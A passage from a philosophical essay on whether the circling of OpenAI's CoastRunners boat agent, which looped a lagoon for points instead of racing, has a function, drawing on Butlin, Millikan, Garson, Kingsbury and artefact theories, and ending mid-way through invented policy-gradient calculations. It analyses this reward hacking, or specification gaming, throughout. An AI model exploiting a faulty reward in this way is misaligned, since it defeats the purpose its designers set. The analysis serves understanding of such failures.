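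| Outputs | The effect of an animal's coat on flies | Key presses, which move the boat and so knock over targets |
| Feedback | How many offspring each animal leaves | Changes in the score |

On Butlin's account, a stabilised feature has the function of doing whatever caused it to be stabilised. The disposition to circle in the lagoon made the boat hit targets repeatedly, which raised the score, and training preserved the disposition because the score rose. The disposition's function is therefore to score points. The fires did nothing to preserve the disposition, so they are side effects.

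The weakest point in applying the theory here is that no published record shows how the habit took hold. However, the agent learned from reward and its laps were precisely timed, so it is hard to think of a plausible history in which the points did not help preserve the habit. It is less certain how to describe the effect that training favoured, because "hitting targets", "raising the score" and "increasing the reward" all fit the same history.

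### A function for the circling and a goal for the agent

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything, whereas an agent pursues goals, and people can judge its behaviour by whether it helps achieve them. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals and that supervised learning, the other main way of training networks from feedback, does not.

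In supervised learning, a training program compares a network's output for each example with the correct answer and adjusts the network's weights. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories by assigning a probability to each. If an internal pattern occurs with images of pandas, training preserves the combinations of weights through which that pattern produces the answer "panda". Features of AlexNet can acquire functions in this way. But its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it cannot learn to give an answer for its effect on what comes later.

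Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, with the game score as its reward. The boat's agent worked in much the same way. Nobody tells such a system which action was correct, and its next input depends partly on its last action. To do well over a whole episode, it must learn to reach situations where more reward is available.

DQN does this by estimating, for each action *a* in each situation *s*, how much reward will follow in the long run. Butlin writes this estimate as *Q(s, a)*. After each action, the program moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

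*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count somewhat less than immediate ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead a boat into a lagoon. Suppose turning into the lagoon gives no immediate reward, and the program's current estimate for the turn is 5. From earlier visits, the program has learned that the best action inside the lagoon is worth 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22, so the estimate for the turn rises towards 27. Staying on the course would hit a target worth 10 at once and lead to a stretch worth 8, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2. The program will come to favour the turn, although staying on the course gives a larger immediate reward.

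The boat's agent may have learned by some other method, but Butlin's conclusion would still hold. He concludes the same about methods that average the total reward following each action and methods that build a model of the environment and use it to look ahead. In all of them, the system comes to produce some outputs because of the later rewards those outputs make possible. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value.

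Butlin argues that learning from rewards is not enough to make a program an agent. Some programs learn from rewards which of several slot machines pays best, but Butlin denies that they are generally agents, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices that come next. The boat's agent clearly meets the condition that actions affect later choices, because every turn of the boat changed what it could hit next.

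We can't explain why a system like this took a certain action without mentioning how the action contributes to reward over an episode. Butlin assigns the resulting goal to the whole system because the whole system produces the sequence of actions. So on his account, the circling has the function of scoring, and the agent has the goal of greater cumulative reward, or return.

This gives some support to Clark's remark that the boat was pursuing the high score as its goal. But Butlin uses "goal" in a weak sense. It does not imply that the system has the goal in mind, as a person might, or that it acts with a purpose rather than out of habit, a distinction psychologists draw for animals.

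A network that learns by imitation is a harder case. Suppose engineers recorded the boat's agent and used supervised learning to train a second network to press the same keys in the same situations. The second boat would follow the same laps and earn the same score. Butlin would deny that it had a goal, since its training rewarded matching the recording and took no account of what each turn led to. He concedes that in a sense the mimic acts for the sake of later reward, because later reward explains why the original agent behaved as it did. But that reward only helped produce the training data and had no influence on how the mimic learned from them.

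Many readers will find it odd that two boats that steer identically differ in this way. Any historical theory has odd results of this kind, and this one is less odd than the case of Millikan's accidental double, because the mimic was trained and its features may have functions of their own. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a human being formed by chance would not be an agent at first.

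### When training stops

Engineers often stop training once a system performs well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. If the boat's policy was already fixed when people watched it circle, the points it scored no longer affected its weights. Someone might conclude that the circling had lost its function, or that the agent had stopped pursuing a goal.

Butlin sees some attraction in this conclusion. If agents are things that can learn to act for later reward, then an untrained system is already an agent and a frozen one no longer is. But he prefers to define agents as systems that perform actions, where an output is an action if the system produces it because of a past process of the right kind. Under this definition, a frozen system is still an agent because its training continues to explain what it does.

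It follows, as Butlin notes, that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. The same seems to apply to the function of circling, since a habit can be more or less stable. The circling need not have acquired its function on a particular lap.

Godfrey-Smith's requirement that selection be recent need not rule out the function either. Unlike a penguin's flippers, a network whose weights stay the same undergoes no later selection for something else, so its training remains the most recent selection in its history. This would change if engineers resumed training with a new reward and the boat kept circling for some other reason.

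A critic may still prefer to judge actions by what happens in a system when it acts, which would make a long history unnecessary. Butlin replies that this view has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons, which lie in how they learned.

### The objection that the program is an artefact

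The boat's agent is an artefact, so what it is for may depend partly on its makers and users. The discussion so far has instead treated it like an animal that has learned a habit. Garson offers his theory as an account of biological function and says that failing to cover artefacts would not be a fault in it. Anyone who uses the parity argument to give the circling a function therefore goes further than Garson does.

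The distinction between living and made things may not matter much to the argument, however. None of the three grounds for accepting retention depends on life, and each applies to the circling. Garson also points out that some selection works through minds, as when animals choose their mates. A peacock's tail has its function because of peahens' past choices, regardless of what any peahen now thinks. Similarly, people's decision to use the score as the reward could be part of the history that gave circling its function, even though those people wanted something else.

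Butlin replies more directly that in every real case the capacity to learn either evolved or came from designers, so forms of learning have functions themselves. He takes this as a further reason to think that what they produce is subject to standards of success and failure. This again distinguishes the boat from the leaking hose, since nobody designed the laboratory to preserve leaks that disabled scientists. People do design reinforcement-learning programs to preserve behaviour that brings reward, so the program was working as such programs should when it preserved the circling.

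This reply shows that a trained program can have functions that come from its training. It is less convincing as a defence of the circling's supposed function, because the learning program gets its own function from people, and different people had different purposes for it. Whoever wrote the algorithm meant it to increase whatever reward it received, and by that standard the training succeeded. The researchers who applied it to CoastRunners wanted a boat that raced well, and by that standard the training failed as soon as it began to favour the lagoon.

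## The view that functions need copying, so the circling has at most a derived one

Many selected-effects theorists would deny that the circling has a function of its own if training only kept that habit while others faded. They think selection gives functions only to things copied from earlier things. A habit that merely lasts in one network was not copied from anything, so it could get a function only from whatever produced it. A training algorithm and the researchers who ran it both produced the boat's habit, and the circling's derived function depends on which of them it comes from.

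### Why copying might matter

The usual argument for requiring copies uses rocks as an example. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, imagines a beach where waves slowly turn rocks into sand. The soft rocks wear away first, so eventually mostly hard ones remain. They remain because they are hard, but nobody would say that their hardness is for withstanding waves. Kingsbury calls this process sorting and denies that it is selection. She thinks it would make sense to give a rock's hardness a function if rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer.

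The rocks lack a line of descent. Each surviving rock was hard from the start, so the waves explain why it is still on the beach but not why it is hard. The boat differs because its steering in the lagoon very probably improved during training. A defender of the copying requirement can accept this and still ask which earlier things were copied to produce the later ones.

Garson rejects the copying requirement but lists Millikan, Godfrey-Smith (*Functions*, 1993), and Neander and Rosenberg (*Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*, 2012) as theorists who explicitly accept it. The requirement is attractive because it rules out functions for the rock in the stream and the leaking hose, which have no ancestors.

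Copying may also help determine which earlier things count as the same type. The philosopher Bence Nanay objected that explaining a heart's function by what earlier hearts did is circular if an organ counts as a heart because of its function. Neander and Rosenberg answered that a woman's heart is of the same type as her mother's and her daughter's because they form a lineage. Nanay replied that nobody can pick out the right lineage without already knowing what type of trait to trace. The boat raises the same problem. Early in training, it may have hit a target twice while moving erratically through the lagoon, which could count as an early instance of circling or as a different behaviour. If later laps were copies of earlier ones, their descent might settle which it was.

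### What Kingsbury concludes about learning

Someone might cite Kingsbury as having shown that learned behaviour has no function, but her conclusion is narrower. She adapts a definition by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, in which selection consists of "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", with the interaction affecting what replicates most. She allows for imperfect copies and proposes three minimum conditions for B to be a copy of A:

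1. A and B have some properties in common.
2. A causes B to exist.
3. B would lack some of those shared properties if A had lacked them.

Meeting all three conditions is not enough. Last week's food may have given someone the energy to get similar food this week, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

Kingsbury applies the definition to operant conditioning. Her example is a pigeon in a box with a button that delivers food. Pecks at the button seem to multiply while floor-scratching and other competing behaviors die out, and she concludes that such conditioning "may well be a selection process".

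Kingsbury hesitates because it is unclear whether one peck descends from another. One peck may not cause the next, since a lasting state inside the pigeon could cause both. Bone marrow, for example, makes one red blood cell after another, but the later cells do not descend from the earlier ones. On the other hand, a mother's heart does not directly cause her child's heart either, and any theory of selection has to let hearts form lineages. Kingsbury therefore leaves the question open until someone defines descent more precisely. The same question arises for the boat's laps of the lagoon. The network's weights produce every lap, and whether one lap descends from another depends on what a training update does to those weights.

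Kingsbury's firmest negative conclusion is about beliefs. A person who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually comes to believe it without trying out rival capitals and keeping the one that works best, so no selection takes place. Kingsbury was arguing against David Papineau, who had proposed that learned beliefs get their functions because learning is a kind of selection. She does not say that learned behaviour lacks functions, and she mentions that beliefs could have derived functions instead.

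The boat's training resembles the pigeon's learning much more than the reader's, because it involves many trials and quick rewards. Someone who accepts Kingsbury's definition could therefore give the circling a direct function if laps count as copies. Millikan treats repeated performances of a learned behaviour as copies. The stricter view, that the circling has at most a derived function, requires the further claim that the laps are not copies.

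Even if training gave each connection in the boat's network a function by preserving it, it would not follow that the circling had one. Kingsbury illustrates why with parts of other devices that come together by accident to form something that opens cans. The blade is for cutting and the handle is for turning a cog, but the whole device is not for anything. The boat's connections did not come together by accident, but any function the whole has must then come from the process that put them together, and not just from the parts.

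### Clay crystals and ball bearings

Garson replies that requiring copies does not exclude trivial cases. One of his examples comes from Mark Bedau, who argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions. Crystals multiply by splitting, and some features could spread because they help crystals split, yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned.

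His other example is a machine that Kenneth Schaffner described in 1993. It clones only the ball bearings that fall into certain gaps. Because of an apparently accidental feature of its design, smooth bearings fall in more often than rough ones, so after a while most of the bearings are smooth. The new bearings are copies, they had rough competitors, and smoothness helped cause the copying. Schaffner thought we would still not want to say that the smoothness had a function.

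These examples are especially awkward for Kingsbury. On her view, the rocks in her example lack functions only because they don't reproduce, and clay crystals come close to being rocks that reproduce. Someone who thinks the crystals have no functions should doubt that reproduction was all the rocks lacked.

Defenders of copying have some answers. Millikan rejects testing a theoretical definition with ingenious fictional counterexamples, and this would rule out the ball bearings as an objection, though perhaps not the crystals. Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition would exclude both, since it requires the copied things to belong to larger systems whose fitness they improve. However, this requirement is difficult to apply to the boat, because it is hard to say what the fitness of a game-playing program would be.

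Garson's reply shows that copying is not enough for a function, but it does not show that copying is unnecessary, because a theorist could require both copying and a further condition. Garson proposes that this condition be membership of a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, and he thinks both kinds of theory need it.

Conley (2020), in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, a review of Garson's 2019 book of that name, doubts that restricting functions to populations can exclude cases like rocks without requiring copying. Garson had said that rocks grinding together in a pile do not form a population, because each one touches only its neighbours. Conley imagines a machine shaking the rocks in a roomy container so violently that almost every rock hits almost every other. The soft rocks still wear away first, and the hardness of the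 others still seems to have no function. Conley suggests that reproductive relationships may be part of what makes a group a population, which would explain why biologists do not count two interacting species as one population. If so, functions would require copying after all, because the definition of a population would include it. Conley offers this as a plausible possibility and does not think it fatal to Garson's theory.

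### How a thing gets a function from its producer

Conley also argues that the traditional theory may not need extending. Evolution shaped the mechanisms behind trial-and-error learning and the competition between brain connections, so those mechanisms have functions in the ordinary way. Their products can then have functions indirectly. Garson puts the argument in terms of Millikan's derived functions. A thing has a derived function if something with a direct function produced it, in the right way, as a means of performing that function.

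Millikan illustrates derived functions with sea otters. A young otter learns from its mother what to eat. The learning mechanism has a relational function, which is to match what the pup eats to what its mother eats. It did not evolve to make otters eat sea urchins in particular. But if the mother eats sea urchins, its current task is to give the pup a disposition to eat them, and that disposition has the derived function of getting sea urchins collected and eaten. If she eats abalones, the same kind of mechanism gives the pup a disposition with a different derived function.

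A connection between brain cells can get a function in the same way. As a brain develops, a pruning mechanism removes some of the connections it forms. Animals have this mechanism because it helped their ancestors by sparing connections that carried useful signals, so sparing such connections is its direct function. Suppose it spares one that carries signals from the eye. That connection has no offspring, so it cannot have a direct function. But the mechanism spared it as a step towards getting signals carried, so it has the derived function of carrying them. Strictly speaking, pruning does not make the connection, so the whole process of growth and pruning should count as its producer.

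Garson's theory gives the surviving connection the same function directly. He accepts that derived functions can cover such cases but, in a passage that Roloff quotes, calls this approach "cumbersome" because it excludes things that don't reproduce and then needs a second kind of function to readmit them. Roloff answers that derived functions are just relational functions redescribed, and that any selected-effects theory must allow relational functions. This seems right. If chameleons change colour to match what they are sitting on, the mechanism responsible has a relational function, whatever one thinks about retention.

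Derived functions also avoid a difficulty in applying Garson's theory to the boat. As Roloff points out, a product doesn't have to go through rounds of selection itself, so nobody needs to find a population in which it competed. The circling could have a derived function even if there is no sensible way to count rival habits inside a single network.

Drug-seeking can have a function on Garson's theory, but Garson and Papineau argued that it has no derived function on Millikan's, because drugs such as nicotine cause the brain to release dopamine without the usual reward. Roloff disagrees. To have a derived function on Millikan's theory, a product needs only to have arisen in roughly the normal way, since otherwise a false belief could not have the function of a belief. Roloff thinks reinforcement by a drug comes close enough. A derived function is easier to defend for the boat's circling,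 because the training program received a real score from the game and, as far as anyone has reported, processed it normally.

### Scoring from the algorithm, racing from the researchers

Evolution did not shape the boat's training algorithm, so Conley's argument does not apply to it directly. To have a function, the algorithm needs a history of copying in human culture instead. Millikan's theory allows for this. In *The Language*, Millikan (2014) says that not all functions come from the selection of genes and gives words as an obvious exception.

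Programmers copy learning algorithms by reusing code or following a published description. They presumably keep using a method because it raises reward more reliably than the alternatives they have tried. If so, the algorithm is a copy of earlier ones that raised reward, and their success compared with rival methods helps explain why people still use it. It then has the direct function of producing policies that earn more reward.

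That function is relational, like the otter's. The algorithm's task is to produce whatever steering earns reward in the game at hand. In CoastRunners this was steering in circles, so the circling has the derived function of scoring points. Millikan would add that this only looks like a new function. She argues that we should describe functions in the most general way that explains how they work, and under such a description the algorithm did the same thing in CoastRunners as it does in every game.

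OpenAI did not name the algorithm, so this part of its history is an assumption. A newly invented method would have no predecessors, so its function would have to come from its inventor's intentions.

The other route is through the researchers' intentions, because in Millikan's theory artefacts have whatever functions their makers intended them to have. OpenAI's researchers trained the policy to race the boat well, so it has the derived function of racing, even though it fails to perform that function when it circles. Millikan notes that things with derived functions are sometimes incapable of performing them because whatever produced them was working in abnormal conditions. In this case, the abnormal condition was a score that did not correspond to good racing.

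| Producer | What it is there to produce | Circumstances | Derived function of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter's learning mechanism | A pup that eats what its mother eats | The mother eats sea urchins | Getting sea urchins collected and eaten |
| Growth and pruning in the brain | Connections that carry useful signals | A connection carries signals from the eye | Carrying those signals |
| Training algorithm | A policy that earns more reward | Targets reappear in the lagoon | Scoring points |
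| Researchers carrying out their plan | A boat that races well | The score serves as the reward | Racing |

Under Roloff's explicit rule, a product gets from its producer only the functions that the producer performs by first making the product. A honeybee's dance, for example, gets the function of sending other bees towards nectar, because the mechanism that produces the dance sends them there by producing it.

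Under this rule, the policy gets a function by both routes, because the algorithm raises reward by producing a policy and the researchers meant to get a racing boat by producing one. Racing still counts as a function even if the researchers' plan went wrong and so arguably did not produce the policy in the normal way, since a badly made can opener is still for opening cans.

The rule also complicates the idea that the circling derives its function from the algorithm. Millikan holds that a biological trait usually has a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and the same may be true of algorithms. Perhaps programmers copied this one because it raised reward and thereby gave them systems that did what they wanted. The circling would then inherit both functions, but it would perform only the first, raising reward without doing what the programmers wanted. Whether it inherits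 the second depends on why people adopted the method, and they may often have wanted only a good score.

Millikan discusses conflicts like this one in her work on language. A sentence has a direct function, roughly its literal meaning, because its effect on hearers explains why speakers keep using sentences of that form. It also has a derived function, which is whatever the speaker means it to do on this occasion. She counts both as functions and writes that they "may conflict". In one of her examples, given by Garson, people use "pass the salt" to get the salt passed, but someone who says it sarcastically may want something quite different. OpenAI's researchers used a learning algorithm somewhat as a speaker uses a phrase. The algorithm's direct function was to raise reward, and the researchers had their own purpose for it on this occasion. The parallel is closer for the algorithm, whose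 direct function conflicts with a derived one, than for the circling, which on the strict view has only derived functions.

Another of Millikan's examples is closer to the case of the boat. A dog brings its master the newspaper for a reward. Suppose, to extend her example, that the master gives the dog a biscuit for every newspaper, and the dog starts taking the neighbours' papers too. The dog's learning mechanism has produced a habit that earns biscuits, which gives the habit one function. The master trained the dog so that it would fetch his own paper, which arguably gives the habit another. It would be odd to insist that the habit has only one of these functions.

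A theorist who follows Millikan can say that the circling performs one function while the policy fails at another. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to rank the producers, and each obvious ranking has a drawback. If the nearest producer always took priority, the circling would be for scoring, but a part made by a badly set machine would be for whatever that machine was there to do, regardless of what the factory wanted. If priority went to the people who set the producer to work, the circling would be a failure at racing, but a speaker's private purpose would override what a phrase is ordinarily for. Requiring functions to come from copying does not favour either ranking, so putting the researchers' purpose first would need a separate justification.

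## The view that designers and users set the function, so the circling is a failure

People made the boat's policy, and we usually find out what a made thing is for by asking who made it and why. This is a reason to put the researchers' purpose ahead of whatever the training favoured. If OpenAI made the agent to race, it fails when it circles in a lagoon, however many points it scores.

### What made things are for

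*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes a definition of artefacts as "objects intentionally made to serve a given purpose". Philosophers disagree about what determines that purpose. Some say it is the designer's intentions, and others the goals and practices of users. Others look to the artefact's role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in managing email, or to its history of selection and use. Selected-effects theories appeal to this history, while the rival view holds that what designers or users want is enough to determine the purpose.

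New inventions support this claim. The first can opener had the function of opening cans before it had opened any. If it had jammed on its first can, it would have been a bad can opener, not an object without a function. A theory that requires successful predecessors has trouble with such cases unless it brings in the inventor's intention, as Millikan does with derived functions. OpenAI's account mentions no earlier agent that had raced well in CoastRunners. The researchers could still have meant this one to race, and on the artefact view that intention is enough to make the circling a failure.

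Some philosophers already apply this view to language models. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's answers can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers, even though it learned only from word patterns. A thermostat has no intentions either, but its makers designed it to display the right temperature, and when it works, what it displays is true. The paper emphasises that ChatGPT's designers succeeded, whereas the OpenAI researchers who trained the boat did not. But a thermostat that has always shown the wrong temperature is still supposed to show the right one, so a device seems to keep its purpose even if it never fulfils it.

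The artefact view also explains how the boat could fail although nothing in the program broke. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that an artefact can malfunction relative to what people intended and still operate just as its structure dictates. Every turn the boat made in the lagoon followed from the network's weights, and was a mistake only by a standard from outside the network.

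### Parts that nobody designed

A clockmaker fits a spring because they believe it will drive the wheels, and that belief helps give the spring its function. The researchers chose a learning method and a reward for the boat, but training set the weights in its network, so nobody chose a weight because of what they believed it would do.

The philosopher Clint Hurshman concluded from this, in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), that the parts of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. A network is opaque when even its engineers do not know how its parts produce its behaviour. This summary of Hurshman's argument comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, which criticises it.

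The argument is about parts, so it is compatible with saying that the agent as a whole was for racing. It would mean that whatever times the boat's turns has no function derived from human purposes. The circling is something the system does, rather than a part of it or the whole. The researchers had no beliefs about the circling until they saw it, so by similar reasoning they gave it no function. On this view, the agent failed to perform its function, and it did so by circling.

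The abstract replies that intentions can reach the parts of a network indirectly. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing, whatever task it was trained on. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next piece of a text. A component's function is then whatever it does to contribute to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows the component exists.

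The author's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals help it do so by forming the plates. The author concludes that forming the plates is the minerals' function.

This is a good reason to doubt that a designer must have beliefs about every part, but a weaker reason to prefer intentions to history. Roman builders presumably kept using the mixture because what they built with it lasted. If so, the plates help explain why later batches contained those minerals, and a selected-effects theorist can give the minerals the same function. The two theories clearly disagree only about the first batch, which was made before anyone had seen that the structures lasted.

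Someone might also object that the minerals merely contribute to the concrete's durability, as clouds contribute to the water cycle, and so have a function only in Cummins's weaker sense. The author answers that people's purposes set a real standard for the whole system, so a component that does not make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning rather than just playing a different role.

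This answer works less well for a system that has never done its job. Roman concrete did withstand the sea, so a faulty batch can be judged against batches that worked. Suppose the boat's network contains a part that detects when a target is about to reappear, and that this part helps the boat circle but does not help it finish the race. If the agent's deployment function is racing, the part has no function and so cannot malfunction. The agent would then fail at racing without any of its parts malfunctioning. To call a part defective, a defender of this view would need a similar agent that races well, to show what the part characteristically contributes to racing.

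### What people want to know about an AI system

The abstract accepts that functions based on training history also allow for failure, but claims that deployment functions better suit the questions people ask about AI systems. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful systems. They mostly ask what a network's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now. Those contributions may differ from the roles that training gave the parts.

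The abstract is about what a network's internal states represent and does not cover what behaviours are for, but its argument applies fairly easily to the circling. Someone who wants a boat that races needs a theory on which this boat has gone wrong, so a theory on which the circling performs its function would be little help to them.

However, predicting failures is one of the aims the author lists, and the training history predicts this one better than the designers' intentions do. Someone who knew only that OpenAI wanted a racing boat would expect the boat to leave the lagoon at the first opportunity, while someone who knew what had earned points would expect it to stay. The history also suggests the remedy, which is to change what training rewards. The network's present weights do explain each turn without any history, as a defender of deployment functions could reply, but in an opaque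 network it is much easier to find out what was rewarded than what the weights do.

Watching what a deep neural network does is sometimes enough to tell whether it fulfils its function. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a paper on explainable AI, this assessment requires breaking the network down into components and finding out what each contributes. But anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it was not racing. Analysing the network's components would be more useful for explaining how the boat circled so well.

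### A racing boat or a test of learning

On this view, the circling is a failure only if OpenAI wanted the agent to race. But OpenAI had no obvious need for a boat that was good at CoastRunners. It was using the game as a benchmark, so perhaps the agent's only purpose was to get a high score, in which case the circling was a success.

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), supported this way of thinking about some benchmarks. When researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, they wrote, it is "unimportant" whether the algorithm exploits a loophole. Specification gaming is even "a good sign", they said, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was set. But the same ingenuity can be a problem for someone who actually wants a robot to stack Lego blocks, which was DeepMind's contrasting example.

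OpenAI's benchmark seems to have had a narrower aim, since it was specifically for racing games and the researchers took the score as a sign of finishing. The remedies Clark and Amodei suggested also support this reading. One was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which might favour finishing because that is the aim of a typical racing game. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat going round in circles. They would have had little reason to look for ways to prevent the circling if they had wanted only a high score. But they wrote this after seeing the result, in an article about safety, so it is weaker evidence of what they wanted when they chose the game.

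Even if the agent was only a test piece, racing could still be the standard for judging it. Suppose a baker tries out a new oven by baking a loaf and judges the result by the colour of the crust. The loaf comes out a perfect brown but raw in the middle. The baker never meant to sell it, yet it is still a failed loaf, because the point was to find out whether the oven could bake bread. If OpenAI's benchmark was meant to show whether a system could learn to race, then the agent failed in the same way. The score also failed as a measure, just as the crust did. Clark and Amodei's title, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, locates the fault there. (A "reward function" is the mathematical rule that assigns rewards, not a function in the philosophers' sense.)

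This is the better reading of OpenAI's purpose, although Clark and Amodei described the benchmark in only one sentence. It does not fully settle what the agent is for, because a deployment function can also come from use. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), in discussing whether laws are artefacts, cites the legal philosopher Ehrenberg, who distinguishes an artefact's design function from its use function. Ehrenberg worries that the design function alone cannot explain how an artefact's function changes or how it looks to later users. Even some people who roughly equate an artefact's proper function with its design function accept that use can eventually replace it.

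Amodei soon used the agent to explain how rewards can go wrong, showing it in a talk and demonstrating it to a newspaper reporter. For this purpose, the boat had to circle rather than race to the finish. Under the abstract's definition, the agent therefore gained a deployment function that the circling performs very well. A defender could say that the original purpose takes priority, but the definition treats design, deployment and use alike. On the artefact view, then, the circling is a failure at what the researchers first wanted, but not at everything people have since used the agent to do.

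### Conflicting functions in one system

Someone who thinks training gave the circling a function can agree that the agent fails at racing. Defenders of learned functions accept similar conflicts between functions in the brain.

Garson and Papineau's best-known example is the cocaine user. On the view they defended in 2019, the user's reward system can have a learned function that conflicts with its evolved one. In another example, from Garson, an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles but also acquire, through selection within one person's body, the function of attacking healthy tissue.

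Fagerberg rejected Garson's theory in 2022 because of such conflicts, but accepts that a trait can have two functions. A male fiddler crab's enlarged claw is both a signal and a weapon, and a claw that looks impressive but grips weakly succeeds as a signal but fails as a weapon. These are two different effects, and the claw produces only one of them. In addiction, Fagerberg thinks, there is only one effect. Drug use changes a part of the brain behind the forehead that seems to help restrain unsuitable impulses. This change is how that part of the brain contributes to drug-seeking, and it is also damage to the ability to make decisions. On Garson's theory, the same effect of the same trait is therefore both a function and a malfunction, in a single sense of "function".

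The objection targets Garson's parity argument, that it is arbitrary to accept functions from evolution but reject functions from retention. Fagerberg replies that avoiding contradictory verdicts is a principled reason for treating the two differently. Artefact functions resemble learned and evolved ones in several ways. Artefacts can malfunction, their functions seem to explain their features, and people can distinguish those functions from accidental effects. If these similarities were enough to bring learned and evolved functions under one theory, that theory should cover artefact functions too, but Garson holds that they are a different sort of thing.

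The first of Garson's two answers is that a conflict between functions is an interesting result, not a flaw in a theory of function. Nobody would reject a theory of how people form beliefs because it implied that someone could hold two conflicting beliefs. This seems right, since the theory of function still specifies which functions a trait has and where each came from. But it will not satisfy someone who, like Fagerberg, wants to define a medical disorder partly as a dysfunction and therefore needs to know whether addiction involves one.

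The second answer is that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, as when selection between individuals favors aggression in water striders and selection between groups opposes it. But the water striders are an imperfect match for addiction. Selection against aggressive groups shows that aggression harms groups, but it need not give anything in the insect the function of restraint. Garson needs a case in which the two levels of selection give one trait contrary functions, which seems possible but is harder to find.

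Requiring copies would not remove the problem, as the antibodies show. The cells that carry a successful antibody multiply, so the antibody spreads by something close to reproduction, and Garson and Papineau say that this perhaps counts as reproduction. A theory that required copying but allowed it within a lifetime would therefore face the same conflict. To avoid it, a theorist would have to treat functions from evolution as a separate kind, as Fagerberg does.

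The boat's conflict may be less troublesome than the brain's. Fagerberg accepts that functions of different kinds can clash, and gives the example of bound feet in nineteenth-century China. They served a social purpose by looking dainty, and for the same reason could not do what feet evolved to do. If racing is an artefact function from the researchers' intentions and scoring is a learned function from training, the boat's functions also differ in kind, and Fagerberg's objection does not apply. The objection has more force against someone who derives both functions from a single theory, as a follower of Millikan might.

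### Why having a function is not a recommendation

On selected-effects theories, saying that the circling has a function does not defend the boat, though people may resist the claim because it sounds like a defence. Garson holds that whether something has a function does not depend on anyone's values, goals or research interests. Male jealousy, for example, may have the biological function of making males wary of a partner's infidelity. If it does, that is because of how it was selected, and finding jealousy ugly is no reason to deny it. Some evolutionary theorists conjecture that psychopathy, or part of it, such as a lack of empathy, is an advantage as long as very few people have it, but they are not recommending it.

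Losing a function can likewise be an improvement. Fagerberg imagines a surgeon who cures an addiction with a precise operation, restoring the patient's normal decision-making. On Garson's theory, the patient's brain is now dysfunctional in one respect, because it can no longer do something it was selected to do. Fagerberg doubts that any biologist would say so. Similarly, an engineer might alter the boat's network weights by hand, without further training, so that it raced well. If the circling had a function, the network could no longer perform it, yet everyone at OpenAI would see the change as an improvement.

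Garson can accept both results, because by "dysfunction" he means only that a trait cannot do what it was selected to do. But he also wants his theory to fit the way biologists talk, and, as Fagerberg notes, he has written that researchers who call a trait dysfunctional often hint that it should be fixed. The word will therefore mislead people who do not know how he uses it.

A function that comes from human purposes need not be a good one. A thumbscrew is for causing pain, whatever anyone thinks of torture. Calling something a failure also doesn't mean that it did harm. Clark and Amodei described the boat's behaviour as "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but worried about what the same kind of mistake could do elsewhere.

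## Whether a training update copies, retains or only alters behaviour

Under Millikan's theory, the boat's circling has a function of its own only if later laps of the lagoon are copies of earlier ones. Garson's theory requires only that the habit outlasted competing habits in a population. To apply either theory, we need to know what a training update does to a habit. OpenAI did not name the boat's algorithm, so we start with an example small enough to work out on paper.

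### Circling against racing in numbers

In this invented example, a policy makes one choice per episode. With probability *p* it circles, for a return of 1.2, and otherwise it races, for a return of 1.0. Its average return is

*J* = 1.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) = 1 + 0.2*p*

so the policy does better the more often it circles.

The policy stores *p* as one adjustable number, the logit θ, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the policy circles half the time. As θ becomes very negative, *p* approaches 0, and as θ becomes very positive, *p* approaches 1. When θ rises by a tiny amount, *p* rises by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount.

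The ordinary policy gradient changes θ in proportion to how steeply the average return rises with it. The return rises by 0.2 for each unit of *p*, and *p* rises by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of θ, so

dθ/d*t* = 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *t* is training time. Turning this change in θ into a change in *p* brings in the factor *p*(1 − *p*) a second time:

d*p*/d*t* = 0.2*p*²(1 − *p*)²

The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's choices, rather than by how much it changes θ. It divides the ordinary gradient by a quantity called the Fisher information, which here equals *p*(1 − *p*). That leaves dθ/d*t* = 0.2, and therefore

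d*p*/d*t* = 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

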